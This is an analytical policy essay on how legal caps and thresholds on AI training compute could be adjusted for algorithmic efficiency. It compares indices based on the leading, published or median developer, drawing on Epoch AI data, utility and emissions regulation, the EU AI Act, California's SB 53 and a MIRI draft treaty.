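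Researchers have measured one lag quite carefully, that of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best models overall. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the most capable open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. It measured capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

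The four-month estimate uses a generous definition of catching up. An open model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the simulations that Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty. If its central score must be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months, but it covered a longer period, starting in January 2023.

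The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which a cap might be meant to limit.

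None of these figures measures how far the median developer trails the leader. Epoch AI compares the leader with the best open model available each day, and most developers, open or closed, are further behind. Four months is therefore closer to a lower limit on the typical lag in capability.

### Smaller budgets or worse methods

It would be a mistake to put a lag in capability into the overshoot formula, because a developer can fall behind through worse methods or through having fewer chips. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also grows 3× a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15× a year, and a four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of

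15^(1/3) = 2.5

Suppose a developer has 40% of the leader's effective compute but trained its model with only a tenth of the leader's actual compute. Its methods must then be about four times as efficient as the leader's, even though its model is less capable.

Something like this may have happened. Epoch AI lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with an ECI of 148.2 and training compute of 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, more than eleven times as much. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. General progress of 3× a year would explain only a 1.7× difference in compute over those months.

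These numbers are enough to show that a regulator can learn very little about efficiency from the open-model lag. They don't prove that Moonshot's methods were better than OpenAI's, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and the public benchmarks may overstate Kimi K2.5's capabilities.

A developer with plenty of chips can have the opposite profile. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, over seven times its figure for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 147.4. xAI was close behind in capability, but on these figures its recipe was much less efficient. To know how far developers really lag in efficiency, a regulator would have to compare their recipes at equal compute, which would require measuring the leader's private methods.

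### How gains reach the followers

Pilz and colleagues compare three groups as methods improve: large investors in compute, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little. If everyone has the same methods and budgets stay constant, the large investors reach each new capability first and the others follow in turn. By the time the others reach it, the large investors have a better one.

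Followers can close the gap only if the leaders reach a limit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where classifiers were already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s and further gains hardly mattered. A training cap would create a similar limit by law. Once the leaders can't use more compute, cheaper training lets others catch up.

Many more developers could soon afford to train at the cap. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computation available per dollar of AI hardware doubles about every two years. If the cap also falls by a factor of three each year, the price of a run at the cap falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. A run that costs $100 million at first would cost about $24 million a year later and less than $6 million after two years. The remaining differences between developers who could afford such runs would come from their methods.

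### The case for typical practice

Late entrants do relatively well under a cap indexed to typical practice. A company that starts in the fifth year with ordinary methods can reach the full ceiling, just as one could in the first year. If the cap instead tracked the leader, and typical practice trailed the leader by one year while efficiency tripled annually, the same company could reach only a third of the ceiling.

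The index also affects how many companies can compete. Pilz and colleagues note that a model may become useful only above some level of performance, and that the few developers who can reach that level face little competition. Suppose a valuable product requires 60% of the ceiling in the five-developer example. Only the leader and the publisher can build it under the leader's index, but the median developer and the follower can too under the median's index, which raises the number of suppliers from two to four.

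This helps competition less in markets where the best product takes most of the revenue. The leader has twice the median developer's effective compute under either index. Pilz and colleagues cite trading and litigation as areas where even a small advantage over a rival can be worth a lot. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, through economies of scale or by building its model into products that people already use. Competition law would probably do more about that than a looser training cap.

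A single error also can't distort a median much. An early version of MIRI's catch-up analysis produced a rate of about 200× a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. With those errors, an index that follows the most efficient model would have cut the cap far too much. One wrong entry can move the median of developers no further than the efficiency of the next developer in the ranking.

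### The case against it

The same property makes the index insensitive to the developer that matters most. Even when every measurement is correct and everybody obeys the rule, just under half of the developers on the list will normally be more efficient than the median, and each of them can lawfully exceed the ceiling if it has enough chips.

The developers that benefit from the overshoot are also those most likely to cause harm with it. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from large investors in compute, which are also the companies most likely to have efficient private methods. The lag may also grow as these companies keep more of their discoveries private. If efficiency triples each year, a lag that lengthened from four months to a year would raise the overshoot from 1.4× to 3×.

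A modest overshoot might be useful, because the leader could use its stronger models for defense, such as finding software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they warn that attack may be much easier than defense in some fields, including biotechnology. A stronger model also doesn't protect against the danger that its own developer loses control of it.

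The leader's overshoot can spread to other developers through distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If a cap held every developer at the ceiling from the start, nobody would have a model above the ceiling to distill. If the cap is instead indexed to the median developer's efficiency, the leader in the example can train a model at twice the ceiling. Anyone with access to that model's outputs could then use them to train another model that exceeds the ceiling, while staying well within the cap.

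## Emissions and utility rules: limits set from the best or the average performer

Regulators of pollution, household appliances and water companies have also had to choose whether to base limits on the best performer or the average one. They set these limits by comparing firms' efficiency, much as AI regulators would with an efficiency index.

In most of these fields, however, efficient firms do less harm. An efficient steelworks emits less carbon per tonne, so the least efficient plants do the most damage, and a strict limit makes them improve. Under a common training cap, the most efficient developer poses the greatest danger. A pollution limit set from the average is therefore lenient toward the least efficient firms, while a training cap set the same way is lenient toward the most efficient developer.

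### Europe's cleanest 10%

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, industrial plants need one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They receive some allowances free and have to buy the rest. The free amount depends on a benchmark, which is a quantity of emissions per tonne of product. Leaving out some later adjustments,

free allowances = benchmark × output

In the EU Emissions Trading System, the cleanest 10% of producers in each sector determine the benchmark, and plants that emit more must buy allowances for the excess (European Commission, *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks*, 2026).

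The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) gives 54 benchmarks for 2026 to 2030. For each product, the Commission averaged the emissions of the most efficient 10% of installations in 2021 and 2022. It compared that average, A, with the benchmark's starting value, B, from 2007/08. It then extended the yearly rate of decline, r, to 2027/28:

r = (1 − A/B) / 14

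new benchmark = B × (1 − 20r)

For grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, the published figures imply a starting value of 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. The best 10% of plants had reached 0.689, a decline of 0.0055 a year. Extending that decline for six more years gives the new benchmark of 0.656. A typical plant in that 10% making a million tonnes of clinker would get 656,000 free allowances and have to buy 33,000, because the benchmark includes improvements the plant has not yet made.

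EU law also requires the total reduction over the 20 years to be between 6% and 50%. These bounds can matter more than the reference population, even when a benchmark nominally follows the best performers. In heat production, the best 10% averaged 7.2 tonnes per terajoule, but the 50% limit kept the benchmark at 31.2, more than four times as high. For hot metal, the liquid iron used to make steel, the best 10% averaged 1.360 tonnes, but the 6% minimum reduction lowered the benchmark to 1.248.

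A training cap could drift from its reference in the same way. Suppose a law bases the cap on the leader's efficiency but never lowers the cap by more than half in a year. If the leader's efficiency triples annually, the leader can reach 1.5 times the ceiling after one year and 7.6 times after five.

Industry objected to the new heat and fuel benchmarks, which fell by 34% according to Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* (2026). The regulation included a commitment to a separate proposal for more free allowances under these two benchmarks. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) describes the resulting proposal to revise both values. An efficiency index that sharply lowered a training cap would probably face similar pressure.

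The EU system also favors cleaner producers. If free allowances would exceed an overall limit, the Commission scales them down, as it did by about 22% in 2020. The most efficient 10% of installations under each benchmark are now exempt from such cuts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Steel made by direct reduction, which avoids the blast furnace, comes under the hot metal benchmark, but the Commission leaves it out when calculating the best 10%. A steelmaker can therefore switch to direct reduction without tightening its own benchmark. That makes sense for carbon, but leaving a much better training method out of an efficiency index would let its inventor exceed the capability ceiling.

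### New and existing plants in the Clean Air Act

Section 112(d) of the US Clean Air Act limits toxic air pollution and sets different minimum standards for new and existing plants. According to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, which quotes the law, a new plant must control its emissions at least as well as "the best controlled similar source." An existing plant must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can set stricter standards, but it can't use cost to justify weaker ones.

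In a hypothetical industry of 25 plants, the best 12% are three plants, which emit 10, 14 and 18 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. A new plant may emit no more than 10 grams, the level of the best plant, and an existing plant no more than 14, the average of the three. The limit for existing plants is 40% higher than the limit for new ones, but even the third-best plant has to cut its emissions by 22%. The usual justification for the difference is that designing good controls into a new plant costs less than adding them to an old one.

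If an AI law treated new and existing developers this way, it would be strictest with the wrong developers. Suppose newcomers faced an index of 6, based on the leader's efficiency, while existing developers faced an index of 4. A newcomer with an efficiency of 3 could reach only half the ceiling, while the leader, with an efficiency of 6, could reach 1.5 times the ceiling. Counting every large training run as new would be more sensible, because a developer can choose its methods again for each run. The lenient standard would then apply only to models that already exist.

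The EPA calculates the floor for existing plants using only those for which it has emissions information. An AI law with similar wording would track the most efficient developer the regulator has data on, so a laboratory with a secret method could stay outside the comparison group.

For categories with few plants, the Act instead sets this floor at the average of the best-performing five, as quoted in a court opinion published by Justia. In the five-developer example, that average would include every developer, so the cap would be the same loose one that the developer-weighted index gives. The best 12% would be less than one developer, which in practice means the leader. Rules that select the best performers in a large industry can give very different results in a small one.

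### Japan's Top Runner standards

Japan introduced its Top Runner programme in 1998 to make cars and appliances more efficient. *Top Runner Program* (2015), a guide from the country's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, explains how officials set a standard. They measure the products on the market, take the efficiency of the best one, and add the improvement they expect by a target year three to ten years away.

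The best small television shouldn't determine how much electricity a large one may use. The standard can therefore be an equation, which *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* gives as

E = aS + b

where E is the permitted energy use, S is the product's size, and a and b are numbers fitted to the best products. An efficiency index needs a similar adjustment for training methods that save more compute in larger runs.

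When setting a target, officials can exclude the most efficient product if the manufacturer sells it at a loss to improve its image, or if its technology is uncertain and its market share very small. They still consider whether its technology could help other products improve by the target year. Excluding such products protects appliance manufacturers from a target that only an experimental product can meet, but under a training cap, the experimental method could be the one that takes its developer above the ceiling.

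Results have mostly been better than officials expected. The table combines figures from *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), by the Energy Conservation Center, Japan (ECCJ), and from a presentation by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC).

| Product | Fiscal years | Expected improvement | Actual improvement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% | ECCJ |
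| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% | ECCJ |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% | ECCJ |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% | ECCJ |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% | APEC |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% | APEC |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% | APEC |

The guide claims that every product category beat expectations, but small air conditioners did not. The figures also don't show how much manufacturers would have improved without the programme. In a more conservative evaluation cited by bigEE, Siderius and Nakagami estimated energy savings of 21% for refrigerators, 37% for televisions and 23% for air conditioners.

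Japanese officials expected refrigerators to use 30.5% less energy in 2004 than in 1998, a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, but the actual gain was 2.2-fold. Japan saves more electricity when manufacturers beat a forecast, whereas AI developers who beat one would exceed the ceiling. An index based on an equally cautious forecast would let them reach about 1.55 times the ceiling.

Top Runner also lets manufacturers keep selling some products that fall below the standard, because each manufacturer has to meet a weighted average across its products in a category, as the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* explains. A laboratory under a similar rule could offset one very large training run with many small ones, but the small runs would not make the large model safer.

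The programme moves slowly compared with AI. Setting one standard takes about a year and a half. In that time, training methods that improve threefold a year would become five times as efficient. Some standards stay in place for much longer. The Nation's *Japan to revise energy-saving targets for air conditioners* (2021) reported that the government was about to revise its household air-conditioner targets for the first time in 15 years.

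### Catch-up and frontier shift in British water prices

Most households in England and Wales can't choose their water company, so a regulator, Ofwat, limits what each company may charge. Every five years it estimates how much an efficient company would need to spend. Its latest review, PR24, covers 16 companies from 2025 to 2030.

Ofwat first uses statistical models to predict each company's routine costs from its circumstances, such as its network and the people it serves. It then makes two deductions for efficiency. The catch-up challenge asks companies to match a more efficient one in the industry. The frontier shift asks all of them, including the best, to keep improving. In simplified form,

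allowance in year t = predicted cost × (1 − catch-up) × (1 − frontier shift)ᵗ

Ofwat based the catch-up target on the upper-quartile company, three quarters of the way up the ranking from least to most efficient. It set the frontier shift at 1% a year. Ofwat's *PR24 redeterminations expenditure allowances* (2025) defends this figure as the middle of its consultants' range and consistent with long-term productivity growth.

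Five companies rejected Ofwat's decisions, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to set their allowances again. The CMA's *Water PR24 References* (2026) kept the upper quartile but lowered the frontier shift to 0.7% a year. The companies had asked for between 0.5% and 0.8%.

Ofwat's frontier shift of 1% and the CMA's of 0.7% produce similar allowances. If a company's predicted cost is £100 million a year and the catch-up challenge is 5%, its allowance in the fifth year is £90.3 million with Ofwat's figure and £91.7 million with the CMA's. Estimates of AI efficiency growth differ far more. If a regulator expected efficiency to grow 2.3-fold a year and it grew sixfold, developers could exceed the ceiling by a factor of about 120 after five years.

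Separating catch-up from frontier shift would still be useful for a training cap, because a regulator could choose the starting index from one group of developers and estimate later progress from broader evidence. In the five-developer example, the publisher is the developer at the upper quartile, so an index set there would let the leader reach 1.5 times the ceiling from the start, even if the regulator predicted later progress perfectly.

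Water regulators have reasons not to base cost limits on the best performer. A company may look efficient because the model omits something about its region, or because it has neglected its pipes. The CMA judged that a limit based on upper-quartile efficiency would protect customers without endangering water supplies. For new investment projects, whose costs are less certain, Ofwat used the median.

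The companies' complaints show how hard these comparisons can be. According to the CMA's provisional findings, Wessex Water objected that the 2024 models rated its water supply 30% inefficient, although earlier reviews had found the company efficient. Northumbrian Water warned that repeatedly using the upper quartile could send allowances into a "downward spiral" because the models might overlook companies' circumstances and the state of their assets. Consultants for a group of Thames Water's creditors argued that the company, an outlier, had too much influence on the models.

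When data are doubtful, a utility regulator such as Ofwat has reason to choose a more lenient reference, because companies may cut maintenance if it asks for too much efficiency. An AI regulator, by contrast, has reason to choose a stricter one, because if it underestimates the leading laboratory's efficiency, that laboratory can exceed the ceiling.

### Yardstick competition

A regulated firm has little reason to cut costs if its regulator then lowers its price to match. The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a solution in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). The regulator sets each firm's price from the costs of similar firms elsewhere and leaves out the firm's own. In the simplest case, with n firms, the price for firm i is

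pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1)

Firm i's price doesn't change with its own costs, so it keeps any savings and can't pass cost increases on to its customers. The regulator doesn't need to know how efficient any firm could become, because it only uses the costs that the others achieve. Ofwat compares water companies in a similar way, although its models also include each company's own costs.

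The same approach would give each AI developer a separate cap, based on the other developers' efficiency. The table applies it to the five developers with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. The fifth column shows each developer's effective compute as a multiple of the ceiling. The last column shows what that multiple would be if the regulator used the most efficient of the other developers instead of their average.

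| Developer | Efficiency | Average of the others | Cap (FLOP) | Reach, average of the others | Reach, best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6 | 2.50 | 4.00×10²⁵ | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Publisher | 4 | 3.00 | 3.33×10²⁵ | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Median developer | 3 | 3.25 | 3.08×10²⁵ | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Follower | 2 | 3.50 | 2.86×10²⁵ | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Last developer | 1 | 3.75 | 2.67×10²⁵ | 0.27 | 0.17 |

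The most efficient developer gets the loosest cap because its own efficiency is left out of the average used to set that cap, which lowers the average. The least efficient developer gets the tightest. Under a common cap, the leader could reach six times the effective compute of the least efficient developer, and these caps raise that to nine times. An efficient regulated utility is rewarded with profit, which encourages others to improve, whereas an efficient AI developer would be rewarded with a more capable model than the law was meant to allow.

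Using the best of the others is safer, but the leader still gets a cap 50% higher than everyone else's. If the leader's efficiency doubled to 12, its reach would also double, because its cap would stay the same under either version.

The one real advantage of yardstick competition for a training cap is that it removes the ratchet effect. The leader even benefits from reporting a discovery, because the report lowers the publisher's cap. If the leader reports a rise from 6 to 12, the publisher's index goes from 3 to 4.5, and the publisher's cap falls by a third.

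For the same reason, the leader could gain by exaggerating its efficiency. Auditors can catch exaggeration more easily than concealment, so the regulator might still learn more than it would under a common cap. But the regulator can't use what it learns to tighten the leader's limit, because laboratories that expected this would have a reason to hide their methods again.

Collusion is another problem, especially with few developers. A developer that reports a low efficiency can raise every other developer's cap, though not its own. If all five agreed to report half their true efficiency, all the caps would double and the leader could reach 4.8 times the ceiling.

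### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Yardstick competition works better in a large industry. If there were 100 developers, with twenty at each of the five efficiency levels, leaving one leader out of the average that sets its own cap would raise that cap by less than 1% compared with a common cap. With only five developers, it raises the leader's cap by 28%. A larger group would also make collusion harder, but it would not stop developers with better methods from exceeding the ceiling.

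The older regulators can also observe efficiency more directly. Officials can buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use, and water companies report their spending. European plants have to apply for free allowances, and the Commission checks their data for gaps and inconsistencies. An AI regulator could similarly allow large training runs only for developers that submit efficiency data, though a laboratory could still withhold its best method.

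The EU's straight-line method of updating benchmarks fits a slow decline in emissions reasonably well, but it would not work for AI, where efficiency improves much faster. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap should fall to a third of its starting value after one year and a ninth after two. A straight line drawn through the starting value and that ninth would reach zero three months later. The regulator would have to extrapolate a constant percentage decline instead and revise it often. A cap left unchanged for five years, the period covered by an EU benchmark or a water price review, would let developers exceed the ceiling by a factor of 243.

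Emissions trading also works only because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. A plant can exceed its benchmark by buying allowances that another plant no longer needs, and the climate is no worse off. If AI developers could trade FLOP in the same way, the leader could buy what the followers didn't use. Total training compute would stay the same, but the leader could train a model far above the ceiling.

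The Clean Air Act is a closer parallel because toxic pollution from a single plant can harm people who live nearby, even if other plants are clean. The Act requires new plants to at least match the best performer, which supports using the leader as the reference when one developer could cause a catastrophe. But the owner of a polluting plant can add better controls later, while lowering the cap on a developer's next training run will not undo the harm if the developer has already lost control of a dangerous model.

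## Whose efficiency AI laws and treaty proposals refer to

The European Union and California use training compute to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but neither caps it. Several treaty proposals would forbid large training runs. None of the texts below contains an efficiency index, but most provide some way to change their limits as technology improves, and their wording gives clues about whose technology counts.

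### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold triggers duties, such as reporting a model or managing its risks, whereas a cap forbids training runs that exceed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that regulators use a compute threshold to identify models for closer scrutiny, because training compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be.

Treaty proposals often use both a registration threshold and a cap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives an example in which US companies register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and may not exceed 10²⁷. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals, of which only four gave figures because the others deal mainly with verification. The table also includes the two laws.

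| Law or proposal | Duties begin above (FLOP) | Training forbidden above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No cap |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The highest proposed cap is 1,000 times the lowest. If methods improved threefold a year, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than six years, so the cap's starting level could matter more than the choice of reference developer for a long time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) says that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation. That is clearly true of Scher and colleagues' proposal, but Miotti and Aguirre would start imposing duties at the same level as EU law.

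Choosing the wrong reference harms inefficient developers less under a threshold than under a cap. Suppose a regulator wants to supervise every model with an effective compute above 10²⁶ FLOP in the five-developer example. If the index follows the leader, the threshold is 1.67×10²⁵ FLOP. The last developer, with an efficiency of 1, would have to report a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, even though the model's effective compute is only a fifth of the regulator's target level, whereas a cap would prevent it from training the model at all.

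If the index follows the median, the threshold is 3.33×10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader could use 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train a model at 1.8 times the level of concern without oversight. A strict reference is therefore easier to justify for a threshold than for a cap, although a regulator that has to review many weak models may have less time for the dangerous ones.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Act judges these capabilities against the most advanced models and classes any model that has them as one "with systemic risk," which brings extra duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it has done so. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic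 risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art." It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments (European Commission, *Article 51*). Recital 111 directs the AI Office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

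"State of the art" could mean the best methods anyone has or the best anyone has published. The European Commission says in its guidance that updates should ensure that the threshold continues to "single out the most advanced models." That describes which models the law should cover, but not whose efficiency the Commission should use to convert their capabilities into FLOP. The Act leaves that choice to the Commission and its advisers.

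### Why better methods could lower or raise a threshold

The earlier formula for a cap also works for a threshold. If Z is the lowest effective compute that the law is meant to cover, and R is the efficiency index, the threshold is

T = Z / R

If the law is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, Z stays constant and the threshold falls as methods improve. If the law is meant to cover only the leading models, Z rises with them. On the figures used earlier, Z would then grow fifteenfold a year and R threefold, so the threshold should rise fivefold a year.

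These two aims soon lead to very different thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the EU threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. Over that period, a threshold tied to a fixed capability would have fallen from 10²⁵ to 6.4×10²³ FLOP, while one tied to the leading models would have risen to 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP, about 870 times the fixed-capability threshold.

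Article 51(3) mentions both algorithms and hardware, which better fits the aim of covering only the leading models. Cheaper chips are no reason to move a threshold tied to a fixed capability. But they let more developers train large models, so a law meant to cover only the leading ones would need a higher threshold.

The choice of reference still matters if the threshold rises. Suppose the most advanced model is the leader's, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at an efficiency of 6, so that Z is 6×10²⁶. An index based on the leader puts the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the leader used. An index based on the published recipe, with an efficiency of 4, puts it at 1.5×10²⁶, and one based on the median, with an efficiency of 3, puts it at 2×10²⁶. The leader's model falls below both of these higher thresholds, so the law would miss the model it was meant to single out.

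The Commission could set the threshold just below the compute used to train the most advanced models, which would avoid having to measure efficiency. But a rival with better methods might match those models with much less compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which scored close to GPT-5 with an estimated 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the EU threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

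### The unfinished EU review

Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and also giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

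An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 but did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's consolidated text from that date still gives 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold.

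If the Commission adopted an efficiency index, basing it on private frontier practice would best fit the stated aim of singling out the most advanced models. The best published recipe fits a narrower reading of "state of the art" and would be easier for outside scientists to check. Typical practice is hard to reconcile with the wording.

Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP is the right threshold for a developer using the published recipe in the five-developer example. The leader's index would lower it to 6.7×10²⁴, and the median's would raise it to 1.33×10²⁵. This twofold range is much smaller than the 870-fold difference between the two aims, so the Commission should decide what the threshold is for before it chooses an index.

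### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An efficient laboratory with little revenue could therefore avoid those duties even if the state lowered the compute threshold.

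The law firm Orrick expects more models to cross the California law's threshold as computing technology advances and investment continues. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the law addresses this "scope creep" with a yearly review. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development," and consider whether the definition of a frontier developer applies to companies that are themselves at the frontier. Both instructions suggest a threshold that rises with the leading models.

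Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the Department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
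- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether people outside the company can verify that decision

Algorithmic efficiency is not on the list, although the Department must also ensure that the definitions reflect "technological developments." The law therefore does not specify whose efficiency should count, and the Department would have to decide with outside advice.

The last three factors favor a plain FLOP figure over a test of effective compute, but the Department could still base that figure on confidential reports from the leading laboratory. Outsiders with reliable compute records could then compare a model's FLOP with the published threshold.

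The choice of reference could affect which models a training threshold covers, as Grok 4 and GPT-5 illustrate. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put training compute at 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5. By those estimates, Grok 4 counts as a frontier model in California and GPT-5 doesn't, although GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could still count as a frontier developer because of its other models.

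If the Department wanted to cover models as capable as Grok 4 and used Grok 4's method as its reference, it might raise the threshold to just under 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 would be far below it. If it used GPT-5's method instead, the threshold would be at most 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP and would cover both models. A threshold based on typical practice could also be too high to cover GPT-5, since the typical developer may need much more compute than the most efficient one. A threshold based on the best published recipe would cover GPT-5 only if that recipe was nearly as efficient as GPT-5's.

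The Department can't change the threshold itself. An earlier version of the bill let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with the advisory report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even a good efficiency index would therefore have no effect until the Legislature acted. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, shows no filing yet.

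### Who could change MIRI's caps

The draft treaty by MIRI's Scher and colleagues goes much further than either law. It caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A developer can't lower its count by using less precise numbers, because the treaty counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

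A technical body would propose changes to these limits. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, could each veto a change. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Each country could therefore also veto the choice of reference. Suppose the technical body cut the cap to 5×10²³ FLOP after discovering that the leading laboratory had doubled its efficiency. The laboratory's home country could restore the old cap after a month by withholding approval. The rival country might also object, because a lower common cap would restrict its own developers just as much.

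The technical body would have much better evidence than today's regulators. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to provide all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. It could therefore measure the efficiency of private methods directly, at least those that developers use in declared runs.

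The starting cap is based on public evidence. Scher and colleagues compare it with the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and judge the cap safe with current algorithms. DeepSeek published most of its method, so the reference for the first cap is in effect the best published method. The treaty doesn't specify a reference for later changes to the cap, which it leaves to the technical body and the Council.

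The first cap also has to allow for progress before the treaty takes effect. MIRI assumes a delay of one to two years, during which methods improving threefold a year would become 3 to 9 times as efficient. If the leader's private methods improved sixfold a year, they would become 6 to 36 times as efficient, so an allowance based on public progress could be far too small.

### What a research ban would do to secret methods

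Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, partly to keep dangerous runs large enough to monitor. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to consist of methods that existed before the treaty.

If everyone obeyed, efficiency would stop improving and none of the three indices would lower the cap any further. But the initial gap between secret and public methods could become permanent, because followers couldn't do the research needed to catch up, and a ban on sharing prohibited research might stop the leader from publishing what it already knew.

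The approved list would determine the size of the remaining gap. In the five-developer example, if the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is right for the published recipe, which has an efficiency of 4, the ceiling is 4×10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The table shows the most that the leader and its rivals could reach, assuming the rivals adopt every method open to them.

| What the list allows | Leader's reach | Rivals' reach | Cap needed to prevent overshoot (FLOP) |
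|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10²⁴ |
| The leader's secret method, for the leader alone | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.7×10²³ |
| The leader's method, published for everyone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.7×10²³ |

Allowing only published methods would make the best published recipe a safe reference, since no lawful large run could use anything better. The leading laboratory would have to stop using its secret method in such runs, and it would presumably lobby against that. If the technical body approved the method for the leader alone, the cap would have to follow private frontier practice. If the body published the method, all three indices would eventually give the same cap. The treaty's articles on definitions and training don't specify whether the list would be public.

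Inspections might narrow the gap even without publication. American and Chinese inspectors would see the training code of the other country's laboratories. They couldn't take away storage devices or data, but they could remember a valuable idea only a few lines long. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

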